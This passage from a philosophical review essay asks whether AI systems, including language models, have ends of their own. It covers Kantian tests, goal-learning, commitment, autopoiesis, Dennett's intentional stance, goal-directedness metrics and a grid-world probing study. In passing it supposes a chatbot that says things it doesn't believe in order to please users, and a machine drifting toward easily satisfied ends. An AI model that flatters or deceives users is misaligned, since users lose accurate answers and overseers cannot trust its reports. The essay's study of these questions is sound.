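From a plan and an ethical principle they derive a *test proposition*, a statement that must be true if the plan is ethical. One of their principles descends from Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. It gives this test:

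◇ₐ P[ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ]

P means that what follows is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that agent a can rationally believe what follows. So the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still held and the agent still acted on them.

An ambulance might have the plan "if siren and lights would get the ambulance to its destination sooner, use them". If every ambulance followed this plan on every trip, whether or not there was an emergency, the siren might stop saving time. That depends on how other drivers would react, which machine learning can help to predict. If most drivers would ignore sirens they heard all day, ambulances would no longer have a reason to use them, so the test proposition is false and the plan is unethical. A narrower plan that reserved the siren for emergencies would presumably pass. Facts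 about drivers determine whether the test proposition is true, but they don't explain why an ethical plan has to pass the test.

Two further principles require a plan to produce at least as much overall benefit as any other ethical option, and not to interfere with other agents' ethical plans without their consent. Kim and colleagues don't claim the three principles are a complete list.

In the ambulance example, agent a is the driver or, if the vehicle drives itself, the designer of its software. The self-driving vehicle therefore follows a rule that its designer has justified, much as the hand-written maze planner steers to coordinates that someone else has chosen. The method could give a machine defensible ends that are not its own.

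It may not guarantee defensible ends either. In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, McDonald (2022) describes plans that pass all three tests and still seem wrong. In one case, the buyer of a self-driving car signs a contract under which the doors stay locked unless the driver is going to do whatever benefits the most people. Everyone could sign such a contract, the buyer has consented, and it maximises benefit. Yet it makes the driver in the locked car a mere tool for helping others. Kant also forbade treating any person, including oneself, merely as a means, and McDonald would give this rule more weight. Applying it takes insight into what a person is and what counts as merely using one. He doubts that a neural network could supply that insight along with the other facts. If he is right, nobody can cleanly separate the facts a machine learns from the judgements people write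 down for it.

McDonald also doubted that machines could work out what would happen if everyone acted on the same plan, a doubt that now looks mistaken. In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) reports asking Google's Gemini to apply Kant's test to Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini stated a principle behind Harry's action, described what would happen if everyone followed it, and rejected it because resources would run out. Asked for other possible principles, it offered three more. Its answer was that a principle of using whatever appliances are available, however inefficient, would probably fail the test, while one for a person who can't afford a better oven might pass. A principle of using the oven just this once and working towards something more sustainable was likely to pass. Sanwoolu points out that Gemini objected to bad consequences, whereas Kant looked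 for a contradiction in what the person wills.

Sanwoolu does not conclude that Gemini is a moral agent, arguing that machines can follow Kant's test but lack the freedom he required. Similarly, a child who tells the truth because her parents forbid lying does the right thing before she understands why. Sanwoolu would also let a machine learn the test by observing someone who applies it. This need not conflict with Kim and colleagues, who accept norms learned from examples if an independent principle has validated them. Somebody would still have to decide whose behaviour the machine should observe.

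Harry's oven also shows why stating a principle is not enough to have an end of one's own. Gemini gave four principles for one action, and its verdicts ranged from rejection to probable approval. Whether Harry acted well depends on which principle he acted on. Similarly, a machine that can produce a respectable principle on request may be acting on a different one, or on none.

### Where a final end could come from

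In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) think a machine should assess which ends are good and respond to reasons for adopting them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had proposed that a machine should try to discover what people want instead of pursuing a fixed objective. Wright and Sparks think this isn't enough, because people sometimes want things that are not good. They don't claim that such a machine would be free in Kant's sense.

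Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, sets out an old argument that no system can reason its way to a new final end. A blow on the head might improve someone's thinking, but it would not count as learning. To learn is to correct an error, and an error presupposes a standard. If a system corrects what seemed to be its final end, it must have measured that end against some further standard. That standard is the real final end, and the supposed one was only a means of meeting it. If the system could learn the standard too, the same argument would apply again. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point about reinforcement learning, where a system gets better at estimating what leads to reward while the reward function stays fixed.

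Petersen replies that a system can learn a final end by making a vague one more specific. Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, begins by hoarding money and finishes by spreading good cheer. He may have acquired a new final end, or he may always have wanted to be happy and been wrong about what that involved. Either way, he learned something about what to live for. Bostrom imagined a machine whose fixed goal is to carry out the wishes written in a sealed envelope. As it learns about the person who wrote them, its guesses about what the wishes are change, and so does its behaviour.

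A vague end can be filled in in different ways, and Petersen proposes choosing between them by coherence. Someone who wants grapes and believes they are out of reach can look for another way to get them or stop wanting them. The person settles the conflict in whichever way least disrupts their other desires and beliefs, so neither the desire nor the belief always takes priority.

His more detailed example is Howard Raiffa, an expert on decision-making who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Petersen invents some scores for the two jobs:

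| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If Raiffa gives the three columns weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Harvard wins 6.7 to 6.1. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, Columbia wins 6.9 to 6.1. The scores don't determine which weights he should use, yet people in his position worry about getting the answer wrong. Petersen takes this worry as a sign that they are trying to serve a further end, such as happiness, which they can't yet state precisely.

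This explains how an agent could revise its ends for reasons, but not how it could get all of them by reasoning. Petersen concedes that one could call coherence itself the "true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal" of such an agent, and that the agent would still need some desires to start from. He also warns that a machine allowed to revise its ends might drift towards ones that are easy to satisfy, as people do when they decide that the grapes they can't reach are probably sour.

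The regress concerns how someone could learn a final end, not whether they could have one, so it doesn't rule out ends that people have without reasoning their way to them. If it showed that nobody can have a final end without first judging it, it would rule out human ends too. A baby wants milk and warmth long before it can judge anything, and evolution and upbringing supply much of what adults want. If people can start with such ends, a machine could too, and it might get them from imitation training.

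A critic could answer that the standard in imitation training is the loss, so anything a network pursues is a means to a low loss. That would be fair for the kind of learner Petersen describes, which measures its own errors and tries to reduce them. But in imitation training a separate program calculates the loss, and engineers stop running it when training ends. Similarly, evolution favoured appetites that led to offspring, but people don't usually eat in order to have children. The regress therefore gives no reason to deny that an imitation-trained network has a final end. It does help explain why the maze robot has no end of its own. Even if the robot has the dock as an end, it has no other desires or beliefs that could give it a reason to reconsider.

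### Commitment and intention

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that language models are incapable of commitment. A person who promises to meet a friend does more than predict that she will turn up. She regards the promise as her own, and if she stays at home she knows she has broken it. For a model to make a commitment like this, Keshet argues, its states would have to be about something for the model itself, whereas a thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it. The model would also have to be able to regard its outputs as its own actions. Keshet concludes that language models are not fit subjects for praise or blame.

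The title refers to how a model writes. A program usually draws each token at random, according to the probabilities that the model assigns, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Keshet denies that this draw is a choice, because chance doesn't make anyone the author of a result. That is true, but the argument depends on whether anything in the calculation before the draw amounts to weighing reasons. Engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and Keshet would not think the model any more committed as a result.

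Keshet says that nothing does, because training teaches a model statistical regularities and not meaning or truth. This describes the training objective of base models best, since developers also reward many current assistants for working code or correct answers. Keshet answers that when models write out their reasoning, the intermediate steps are still sequences of predicted tokens. But this describes only the format of the output and leaves open what the network computes to produce it.

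The main opponents of this view are *functionalists*, who hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of the part it plays in producing behaviour. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also require the right processing between input and output. If a system had that too, Keshet would need to explain what was still missing. Petersen, who accepts functionalism, adds that a superintelligent machine that behaved as if it valued only paperclips would be just as dangerous even if philosophers denied that its values were genuine.

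Keshet also objects, more concretely, that a model may write that people ought to keep promises and, in another context, justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. The claim of incapacity is doubtful, since a current model given both passages in one prompt can at least try to reconcile them. But unless developers give it a memory, what it says in one conversation cannot bind it in the next. A person's promise does carry over, so the difference is real, but better engineering might remove it.

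Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about responsibility. Nobody blames a cat for stalking a bird, yet the cat is plainly trying to catch it. Commitment may be necessary for an end of one's own but not for a represented end.

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models have the intention to communicate. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is and naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so what she said seems to depend on what she intended. If a speaker had no intentions, nothing would determine which kind of bat the sentence was about.

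Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models are in this position. Tokenising programs divide text for efficient processing rather than by meaning, and they give "bat" the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The model is then trained only to predict tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if models have implicit intentions at all, these are intentions to predict the missing token. This allows more than Sutton did when he denied that next-token prediction was a goal. It also shows how narrow their conclusion is, because a system could have ends without intending to communicate anything. For example, the maze robot might be trying to reach the dock although its turns have no meaning.

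The point about numerical codes holds only for the first step of processing. Most language models are *transformers*, networks that represent each word differently depending on the words around it. In Sanwoolu's examples, "Speak no lies" and "He lies down", the other words show which sense of "lies" is relevant. Sita's sentence alone doesn't give a network enough context to identify the relevant sense, but a conversation about cricket would.

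Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen raise a different objection, that speakers can borrow a word's meaning from their community. For example, Lucy first hears of the mathematician Peano on an unreliable website, where she reads that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she refers to Peano, even though her claim is false because Gödel proved it. Language models also get their words from a community that uses them meaningfully. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a borrower must intend to use the word as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Borrowing also wouldn't settle which meaning of "bat" a speaker intended.

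Their own account of ordinary speakers weakens this answer. They accept that people rarely form explicit intentions about what words mean, and say that an implicit intention is a connection between a speaker's internal representations and what the speaker says. Whether a network contains such connections depends on how it works, and researchers can't establish that just by describing how engineers trained it.

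### Keeping oneself in existence

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) consider a bacterium that swims towards sugar an agent, even though it has no intentions to communicate and makes no promises. Its metabolism continually rebuilds its parts and the membrane around them. If this process stopped, the bacterium would fall apart, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks, and it adjusts its movements accordingly.

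The paper applies three conditions for autonomous agency, which Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009 after looking for what existing definitions of agency have in common. The bacterium meets all three. Under *individuality*, a system must produce or at least sustain itself. Under *normativity*, its goals must arise from what it needs in order to continue. Under *interactional asymmetry*, it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings, unlike a hospital patient whose nurse does everything for him. The paper doesn't restrict goals to biological survival, because a person's habits can also sustain one another. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to write well, and the writing helps to keep her a philosopher.

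They argue that a language model fails the first two conditions. People build it and keep it running, its goals come from a loss function it had no part in setting, and answering badly doesn't threaten its existence. As evidence that nothing is at stake for it, they note that models can often find mistakes in their earlier output when asked, but don't notice them otherwise. That evidence is out of date, because developers now train models to check their work and backtrack without being asked. The authors also accept that memory, planning and tools help a model partly meet the third condition.

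On this view, the maze robot comes closer to having ends than a chatbot does, because it keeps itself running by driving to the dock. But if it misses the dock it merely stops, and an operator can recharge it a month later, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down permanently. For Barandiaran and Almendros, this means the bacterium has something to lose, while the robot is only switched off.

A functionalist would ask why having ends should require judgement, commitment or life. A person who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella is drawing an inference from information about the world, and a language model can draw the same inference. Barandiaran and Almendros think this approach is too liberal, because it risks counting any output of a machine as an action. But their own conditions become less strict once habits count. They could say that a hunger striker who endangers her body for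 a cause is preserving her identity as someone who stands up for it. If a self-sustaining pattern of activity is enough, it is less clear why the pattern has to belong to something alive. An AI agent that keeps notes on its projects, plans from them and revises them would have at least some of that structure.

The bacterium also shows that these authors' arguments set different requirements for having ends. By Barandiaran and Almendros's standard it has goals, although it can't judge, promise or respond to an argument. A machine that could do all those things might still fail their test because it did not sustain itself. The authors largely agree that current language models fall short, but a model could meet one author's requirement and still fail another's.

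### Letting people and models choose their goals

Most tests of AI systems set a goal and measure how well the system reaches it. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let players choose their own goals. In their game, an apprentice alchemist can brew six potions. On each turn the player picks a potion, then picks two or four ingredients in order, and learns whether the recipe was right. A random guess succeeds one time in 12 for the short recipes and one in 24 for the long ones. Some recipes give clues to others. After a short practice, players had 144 turns to work on any potions they liked. A surprise test then covered all six potions and two new ones whose recipes players could infer from what they had learned. The human players had been offered no reward for learning the recipes.

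The team compared existing data from 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. Four were general-purpose models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fifth was Centaur, which its developers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments to behave like people. The models played a text version that kept the record of earlier turns in the prompt.

People spread their choices widely. They tended to learn one recipe after another and then rehearse them in cycles. They brewed the chosen potion correctly on 40 per cent of the free turns and got 64 per cent right in the test on the same six potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people on the free turns but much worse in the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it. Claude did poorly throughout, though it improved when acrobatic moves replaced the potions. Gemini came closest to people in how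 often it repeated a potion or chose an easy one, and its test score was nearly perfect, but it spread its choices less evenly. Centaur switched potions more often than people did. Asking models to reason step by step, or to act as human participants, made little difference to the overall result.

The experiment measures whether models choose goals as people do, not whether they have ends. A model that brews the same potion repeatedly may be pursuing success more single-mindedly than a curious person does. Centaur's results show that training on human choices need not reproduce the way people select goals, but a system with unusual goals could still have goals. The general-purpose models had also gone through reward training, so the comparison can't isolate the effects of imitation. The authors add that newer models might behave differently, although their conclusions held when the more recent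 GPT-5.4 played the version made for people.

Gemini, Claude and Centaur tended to prefer whichever potion came first in the list, and Qwen3 preferred later ones, although a potion's position had nothing to do with its recipe. People showed no such bias. A choice that depends on list order is unlikely to reflect an end adopted for reasons. But GPT-5 had no such bias either, and nobody gave the players a reason to change their minds. If the researchers had announced the test halfway through, they could have seen which players turned to the recipes they had neglected. Even that would have shown only that a player could change potions to do well in the game, not that it could question whether doing well was worthwhile.

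## The view that a system has whatever ends best explain its behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had objected to Dretske's learning requirement, asked for much less than judgement, commitment or life. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. Philosophers call this kind of theory *interpretationism*. On this view, as-if ends are no different from real ones, because a system has any end whose attribution predicts its behaviour well enough.

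*What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) sets out Dennett's three ways of predicting behaviour. Someone who takes the *physical stance* towards the maze robot calculates its movements from the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that it will work as its makers intended. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* works out what the robot ought to believe and want, given what it can perceive, its needs and its history, and then expects it to do whatever would be rational. If a thirsty animal can see a pool, the intentional stance predicts that it will walk to the water, unless it believes that a predator is waiting there. The stance doesn't predict how fast the animal will walk or which path it will take.

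On this view, how a system was trained matters only as evidence of its ends. The Q-learning robot and the network that engineers fitted to its moves make the same turn at every junction, so the same attributions predict the behaviour of both, and both have the same ends. Likewise, a swampman who asks for a towel wants one. A system also doesn't need readable rules to have ends. Frankish stresses that a desire may be implicit in a system's whole composition and go unstated until an interpreter states it. An engineer who searched the maze network and found no stored goal would therefore not have shown that it had no goal.

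Dennett added that observers should take the intentional stance only where it gives them predictive power they can't feasibly get in another way, and should attribute nothing more specific than their predictions require. It may be useful to think of a thermostat as wanting to keep something steady, but it can't tell a room from anything else, so it has no beliefs about rooms. Similarly, the maze robot has only ever encountered a powered dock together with a lit lamp, so its driving so far gives no reason to attribute the end of charging rather than the end of reaching the lamp.

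### Libraries and librarians

People who doubt that chatbots have ends need another way to explain what chatbots do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) begin *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* by defending a version of this idea. A photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the original page does. A model's new sentences could inherit their meaning in a similar way, if the model reliably carries over the features that make its training text intelligible.

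Invented names are harder to explain. In one of Lederman and Mahowald's examples, a model asked to rename a historical figure in a story calls Robespierre "Marion Starlight". Nobody had used that name for him, so the model had no earlier use to inherit. On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to someone. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such cases are some evidence that language models have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also link meaning to intention, but they reason from the absence of intentions to the absence of meaning. Lederman and Mahowald admit that a defender of the library view could deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

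Interpretationism offers an account of what such intentions would be. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how many circumstances it covers and how easy the predictions are to work out. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model will probably add that Lu teaches, does research and reads French. An observer could in principle derive these answers from the training data and the weights, but it is far easier to assume that the model believes what the user told it. Attributing beliefs also helps predict what follows from the model's errors. If the model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, an observer can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's answers on every subject contradicted one another, attributing beliefs to it would predict nothing, and interpretationists would stop doing so.

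Lederman and Mahowald don't expect interpretability research to weaken this case. They compare a detailed explanation of a network's activity to a neuroscientist's explanation of a brain. Learning how neurons work doesn't show that people want nothing, and using neuroscience to predict whether a friend would like a coffee would be very laborious.

### Is a chatbot's behaviour stable enough?

A model's beliefs about Lu don't show what it is trying to do. For an interpretationist, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore ask whether chatbots act in a sufficiently organised way. They don't think it matters that most chatbots can only produce text, since a person who could act only by typing could still want things. Their most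 striking evidence comes from coding agents, which divide a task into subgoals, edit files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a plan and follow it.

Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. Users set the agents' goals, and each session typically starts without memory of the last. These points seem weak by interpretationism's own standard. An employee whose manager tells her to book a flight has the end of booking it, even if she forgets about it the next day. A more serious problem is that behaviour depends on pretraining, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them.

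Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the greatest threat to the view that chatbots have beliefs and desires. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and others have noted that a slight change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another wrote. Alternatively, a single goal such as pleasing the user might explain all the variation, and the model might sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second reply needs an independent account of what pleases users, because otherwise almost any answer could count as an attempt to please. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether chatbots have beliefs and desires.

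### Frankish's chat game

Frankish thinks that chatbots have millions of beliefs and only one final end. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day and that his bride was in Berdychiv. When Frankish described a reader, Sally, who wanted to visit the town where Balzac married, it said she should go to Berdychiv. Anyone who credited the model with the single belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv could have roughly predicted all these answers.

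Frankish sees no similar case for a desire to inform or help anyone. People want to communicate because they need one another's cooperation, whereas a language model has no needs. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves are most simply explained by a desire to play chess, not by a desire for pleasure or company. He proposes that a chatbot wants to play the *chat game*, in which the player answers each input with text that is suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules for a session by asking for fiction or verse. Any other desire the chatbot has is a means of making its next move. He calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have a lot of knowledge but almost no desires.

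Frankish also considers the end that Patel proposed to Sutton, predicting the next token. An observer could interpret a chatbot as having this end, but to predict its behaviour they would have to credit it with extremely detailed beliefs about sequences of words. That would be no easier than working from the chatbot's design.

His appeal to needs fits badly with the rest of his argument. If successful prediction is enough for having a desire, a system shouldn't also need to have something at stake, which is what Barandiaran and Almendros require. Parsimony is a better reason for his conclusion. If a desire to play the chat game predicts everything that a desire to help would predict, an interpreter can leave out the desire to help.

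But the most parsimonious explanation is different for newer systems. Frankish argues that people aren't merely playing the chat game because their talk is part of a much larger web of behaviour, which only a wider range of desires can explain. Coding agents now also do much more than talk, and may edit files and run tests for hours before reporting to anyone. The hypothesis that such an agent wants the tests to pass predicts its edits better than the hypothesis that it wants to give a cooperative answer. By Frankish's reasoning, the agent therefore has ends beyond conversation.

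### The network or the character

A base model can continue an interview with a miser or one with a saint. The easiest way to predict the miser's next line is to assume that he wants money. But the same network writes the saint's lines, and anyone who attributed greed to the network would predict those badly.

Simulator accounts therefore separate the network from the characters. *the void*, an essay about chatbots' personalities, calls the language model a simulator and the character it simulates a simulacrum. Role-play accounts compare the network to an actor. Someone who plays Macbeth doesn't want the Scottish throne, but the audience can follow the play only by assuming that Macbeth does. The actor also has ends offstage, such as earning a living, and the comparison leaves open whether a network has anything similar. Playing Frankish's chat game might be the network's end, while its characters'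 ends change from one conversation to the next.

Developers have made one character much more likely than the rest. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on chat sessions written by people, to teach it to play a helpful assistant, and then refined its performance with reward training. The character had little detail at first, and ChatGPT's prompt identified it as a language model from OpenAI but added little else. This training may provide some of the stability that Goldstein and Levinstein look for, but it stabilises the assistant's ends, and the network can still write other characters.

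In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers tries to identify what users are talking to. According to Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers considers the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual copy of the model, and a "thread" that may pass through several pieces of hardware. He chooses virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once, with a different aim in each, so the model as a whole is a poor match for what a user is addressing. Chalmers's answer resembles Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that there is a separate agent for each conversation.

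Chalmers says that these entities have *quasi-desires*. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing a desire, whether or not the desire is genuine. Congdon thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether such a system also has genuine desires. A strict interpretationist sees no further question, because on that view having a desire is nothing more than being interpretable in this way. An interpretationist can also accept that both the character and the network have ends. The character's ends better predict the rest of a conversation, but an observer who wants to know what the network will do under another user's instructions has to look for something more general.

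### Measuring how well an end predicts behaviour

Dennett's idea relies on an informal judgement that one explanation predicts better than another. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces that judgement with a numerical measure, which compares the predictions of a model that assumes an end with those of pure chance.

The calculation starts with a candidate end in the form of a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. An agent with that end might pursue it skilfully or clumsily. For every level of success, the method therefore finds the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, these policies have the form

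p(a|s) = exp(β·U(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·U(s, a′))

where the sum covers all the available actions a′. If β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The method picks the β that best predicts what the system does. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the system's actual actions, minus the logarithm of the probability that chance would give them.

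Suppose the maze robot takes the best of four exits 90 per cent of the time. The best exit has a utility of 1 and the others 0. The best prediction comes from setting exp(β) to 27, because 27/(27 + 3) is 0.9, and this leaves 1/30 for each wrong exit. The score is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln(1/30) − ln(1/4) ≈ −0.095 − 0.340 + 1.386 ≈ 0.95

The score is measured in *nats*, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A robot that chose at random would score 0 and one that never erred would score about 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. The maximum rises with the number of options and decisions, so a score means little unless the maximum is also given.

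A system that reliably avoids an outcome can score as highly as one that reliably reaches it, since neither result looks like an accident. A system that can't affect an outcome always scores 0 for it. This agrees with part of Sutton's argument, because a model in pretraining can't influence which text arrives. But the model does affect whether its predictions match the text, so it can score well for the end of matching it. AlexNet can likewise score well for the end of giving correct labels. The mouse's task has the same form as image classification, with one observation and one output that is right or wrong. Butlin denies that AlexNet pursues anything, but this measure can't be used to draw the distinction he makes between AlexNet and an agent.

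MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent that had to reach a square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. The more often the agent moved at random, the lower its score. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because an agent can reach a large target more easily by accident. But the score stayed high when they let the algorithm search for the best-fitting end instead of supplying one. The agent had been heading for the nearest goal squares, so an end that included only those squares predicted its moves better than the end they had supplied.

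### Does every behaviour fit some end?

On this view, a robot that drives in circles might count as wanting to drive in circles, and a falling apple as wanting to reach the ground. If every behaviour fits some end, saying that a system has an end tells us nothing about it.

Lederman and Mahowald reply that the apple's supposed desire to fall has no predictive power. Nobody can say when the apple has this desire without first watching it fall, and gravity gives more accurate predictions over a wider range. A person's desire for coffee, however, also predicts her behaviour in other situations, for example that she will refuse a fifth cup and may want another tomorrow.

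The mathematical version of the objection is that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if its end is defined as performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring pursuit of outcomes that exclude the system's own actions, such as its position in a maze. They point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. Frankish's chat game could have the same problem, because its moves are the chatbot's own words. Saying that a chatbot is playing the game well is informative only if somebody sets the standards for a good answer before seeing what the chatbot writes.

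Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead restrict the ends to *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere. A reward that can vary at every step can fit very many policies, but a sparse reward fits fewer. One version of their measure is how much more likely a policy is to appear among near-optimal policies for sparse rewards than among policies drawn at random. In small simulated worlds, they trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in place, which reward-seeking policies seldom did.

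Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama 2, scoring some on every token and others on only one or ten. Using the models' internal activity, a classifier could distinguish these versions, even on a second set of mathematics problems. This shows that the classifier can detect how they fine-tuned a model, but not that a model scored on fewer tokens is more goal-directed.

These replies answer the charge that every end fits equally well, but observers must still choose which outcomes to test and how heavily to penalise complicated ends. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard make a broader criticism in *Goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder* (2025). *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the claim that behavioural measures falter when goals are coarse or underspecified,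 under uncertainty, and when several agents interact. The maze illustrates each difficulty. "Stay charged" permits many routes, and the recordings don't separate the dock from its lamp. A robot with a dirty camera may take a wrong turn for a sensible reason, and two robots that block each other may both fail.

Interpretationists disagree about how much this criticism matters. Xu and Rivera take Dennett to mean, roughly, that no fact independent of observers settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Frankish takes him to mean that observers can pick out real patterns in behaviour. On Frankish's reading, observers choose which end to test, but the system's behaviour determines how accurate the predictions based on that end are.

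A low score is also hard to interpret, because the system may lack the ability or may not be trying. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) therefore measure goal-directedness relative to the system's abilities. A robot should lose marks for driving into a dead end only if a separate test shows that it can recognise one. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt's team found that goal-directedness in language models is measurably different from performance and carries over from one task to another.

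### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues examined a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, the full layout of each maze as a grid of symbols. They prompted it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it reasoned briefly before each move. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes. The team compared the model's moves with the shortest routes.

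The system's moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but only two-thirds of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. The team then reflected or rotated the grids, swapped their rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. These changes made no significant difference, though they would have exposed a simple habit of turning one way, just as releasing a rat from the opposite arm of a maze would.

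Three further tests used keys. In the first, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In the second, there was no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In the third, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grid without a key.

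Removing the door resembles outcome devaluation, because it makes an instrumental end worthless while the final end stays the same. The model usually passed this test. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it sometimes failed because training text, in which keys often mean progress in a game, competes with the instruction in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at some length how keys and doors work. An interpretationist can say that the model wants to reach the goal and has a weaker attraction to keys. This description predicts its moves better than either end alone, but it makes the model look less like a single-minded agent.

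The team next trained *probes*, small models that extract particular information from a network's internal activity. One probe, using activity recorded just before the model began to reason, identified what was in each square with about 70 per cent accuracy. It was poor at identifying walls and located the model and the goal only roughly, but its best guesses for both positions were on average less than two squares out, even on the largest grids. A simpler, linear probe was only 39.1 per cent accurate on grids where the first was 75.7 per cent accurate, which suggests that the network doesn't store the map in a simple form.

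Arghal and colleagues used these reconstructed maps to test whether the model erred because it lacked information or because it wasn't pursuing the goal. If the model misjudged where the goal was, a move in the wrong direction might still be right on its own map. On average, 57.9 per cent of its mistakes were optimal moves on the reconstructed map. This supports the idea that many failures came from poor information, but some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the true grid matched more of the model's moves (about 87 per cent) than the reconstructed maps did (82.5 per cent). The team attributes the shortfall to the probe, which was limited to one square for the goal even when the model's information was vague. Allowing several candidate squares raised the match above that of the true grid, but it also made it easier for a move to count as correct.

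Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Guessing is a low standard here, because routes often continue in one direction for several squares. After the model reasoned, longer plans and the map both became harder to decode, as if the model had narrowed its focus to the next step.

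A probe can show that a network contains information, but it takes a further test to show that the network uses it. The team ran the model on pairs of grids in which the model or the goal was in a different position, and copied internal activity from one run into the other. Copying the activity at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying it at every layer at once did, either at the grid's symbols or just before the answer. But replacing everything the network has computed about a grid is close to giving it a different grid, so this result doesn't identify a particular state that represents the goal.

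The study gives good evidence that a language model can pursue an end assigned to it in words. It can't show that imitation alone produces this ability, because OpenAI also trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning. The model's persistence towards the goal could come from the text it learned to predict, from the rewards or from both. Butlin could accept every result and attribute that persistence to the rewards. Repeating the tests on a base model would help, although a base model might fail only because it is bad at following instructions. A network trained only on recorded routes, with no prompt naming the goal, would be a fairer test of imitation.

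## The view that ends are internal states that imitation can produce

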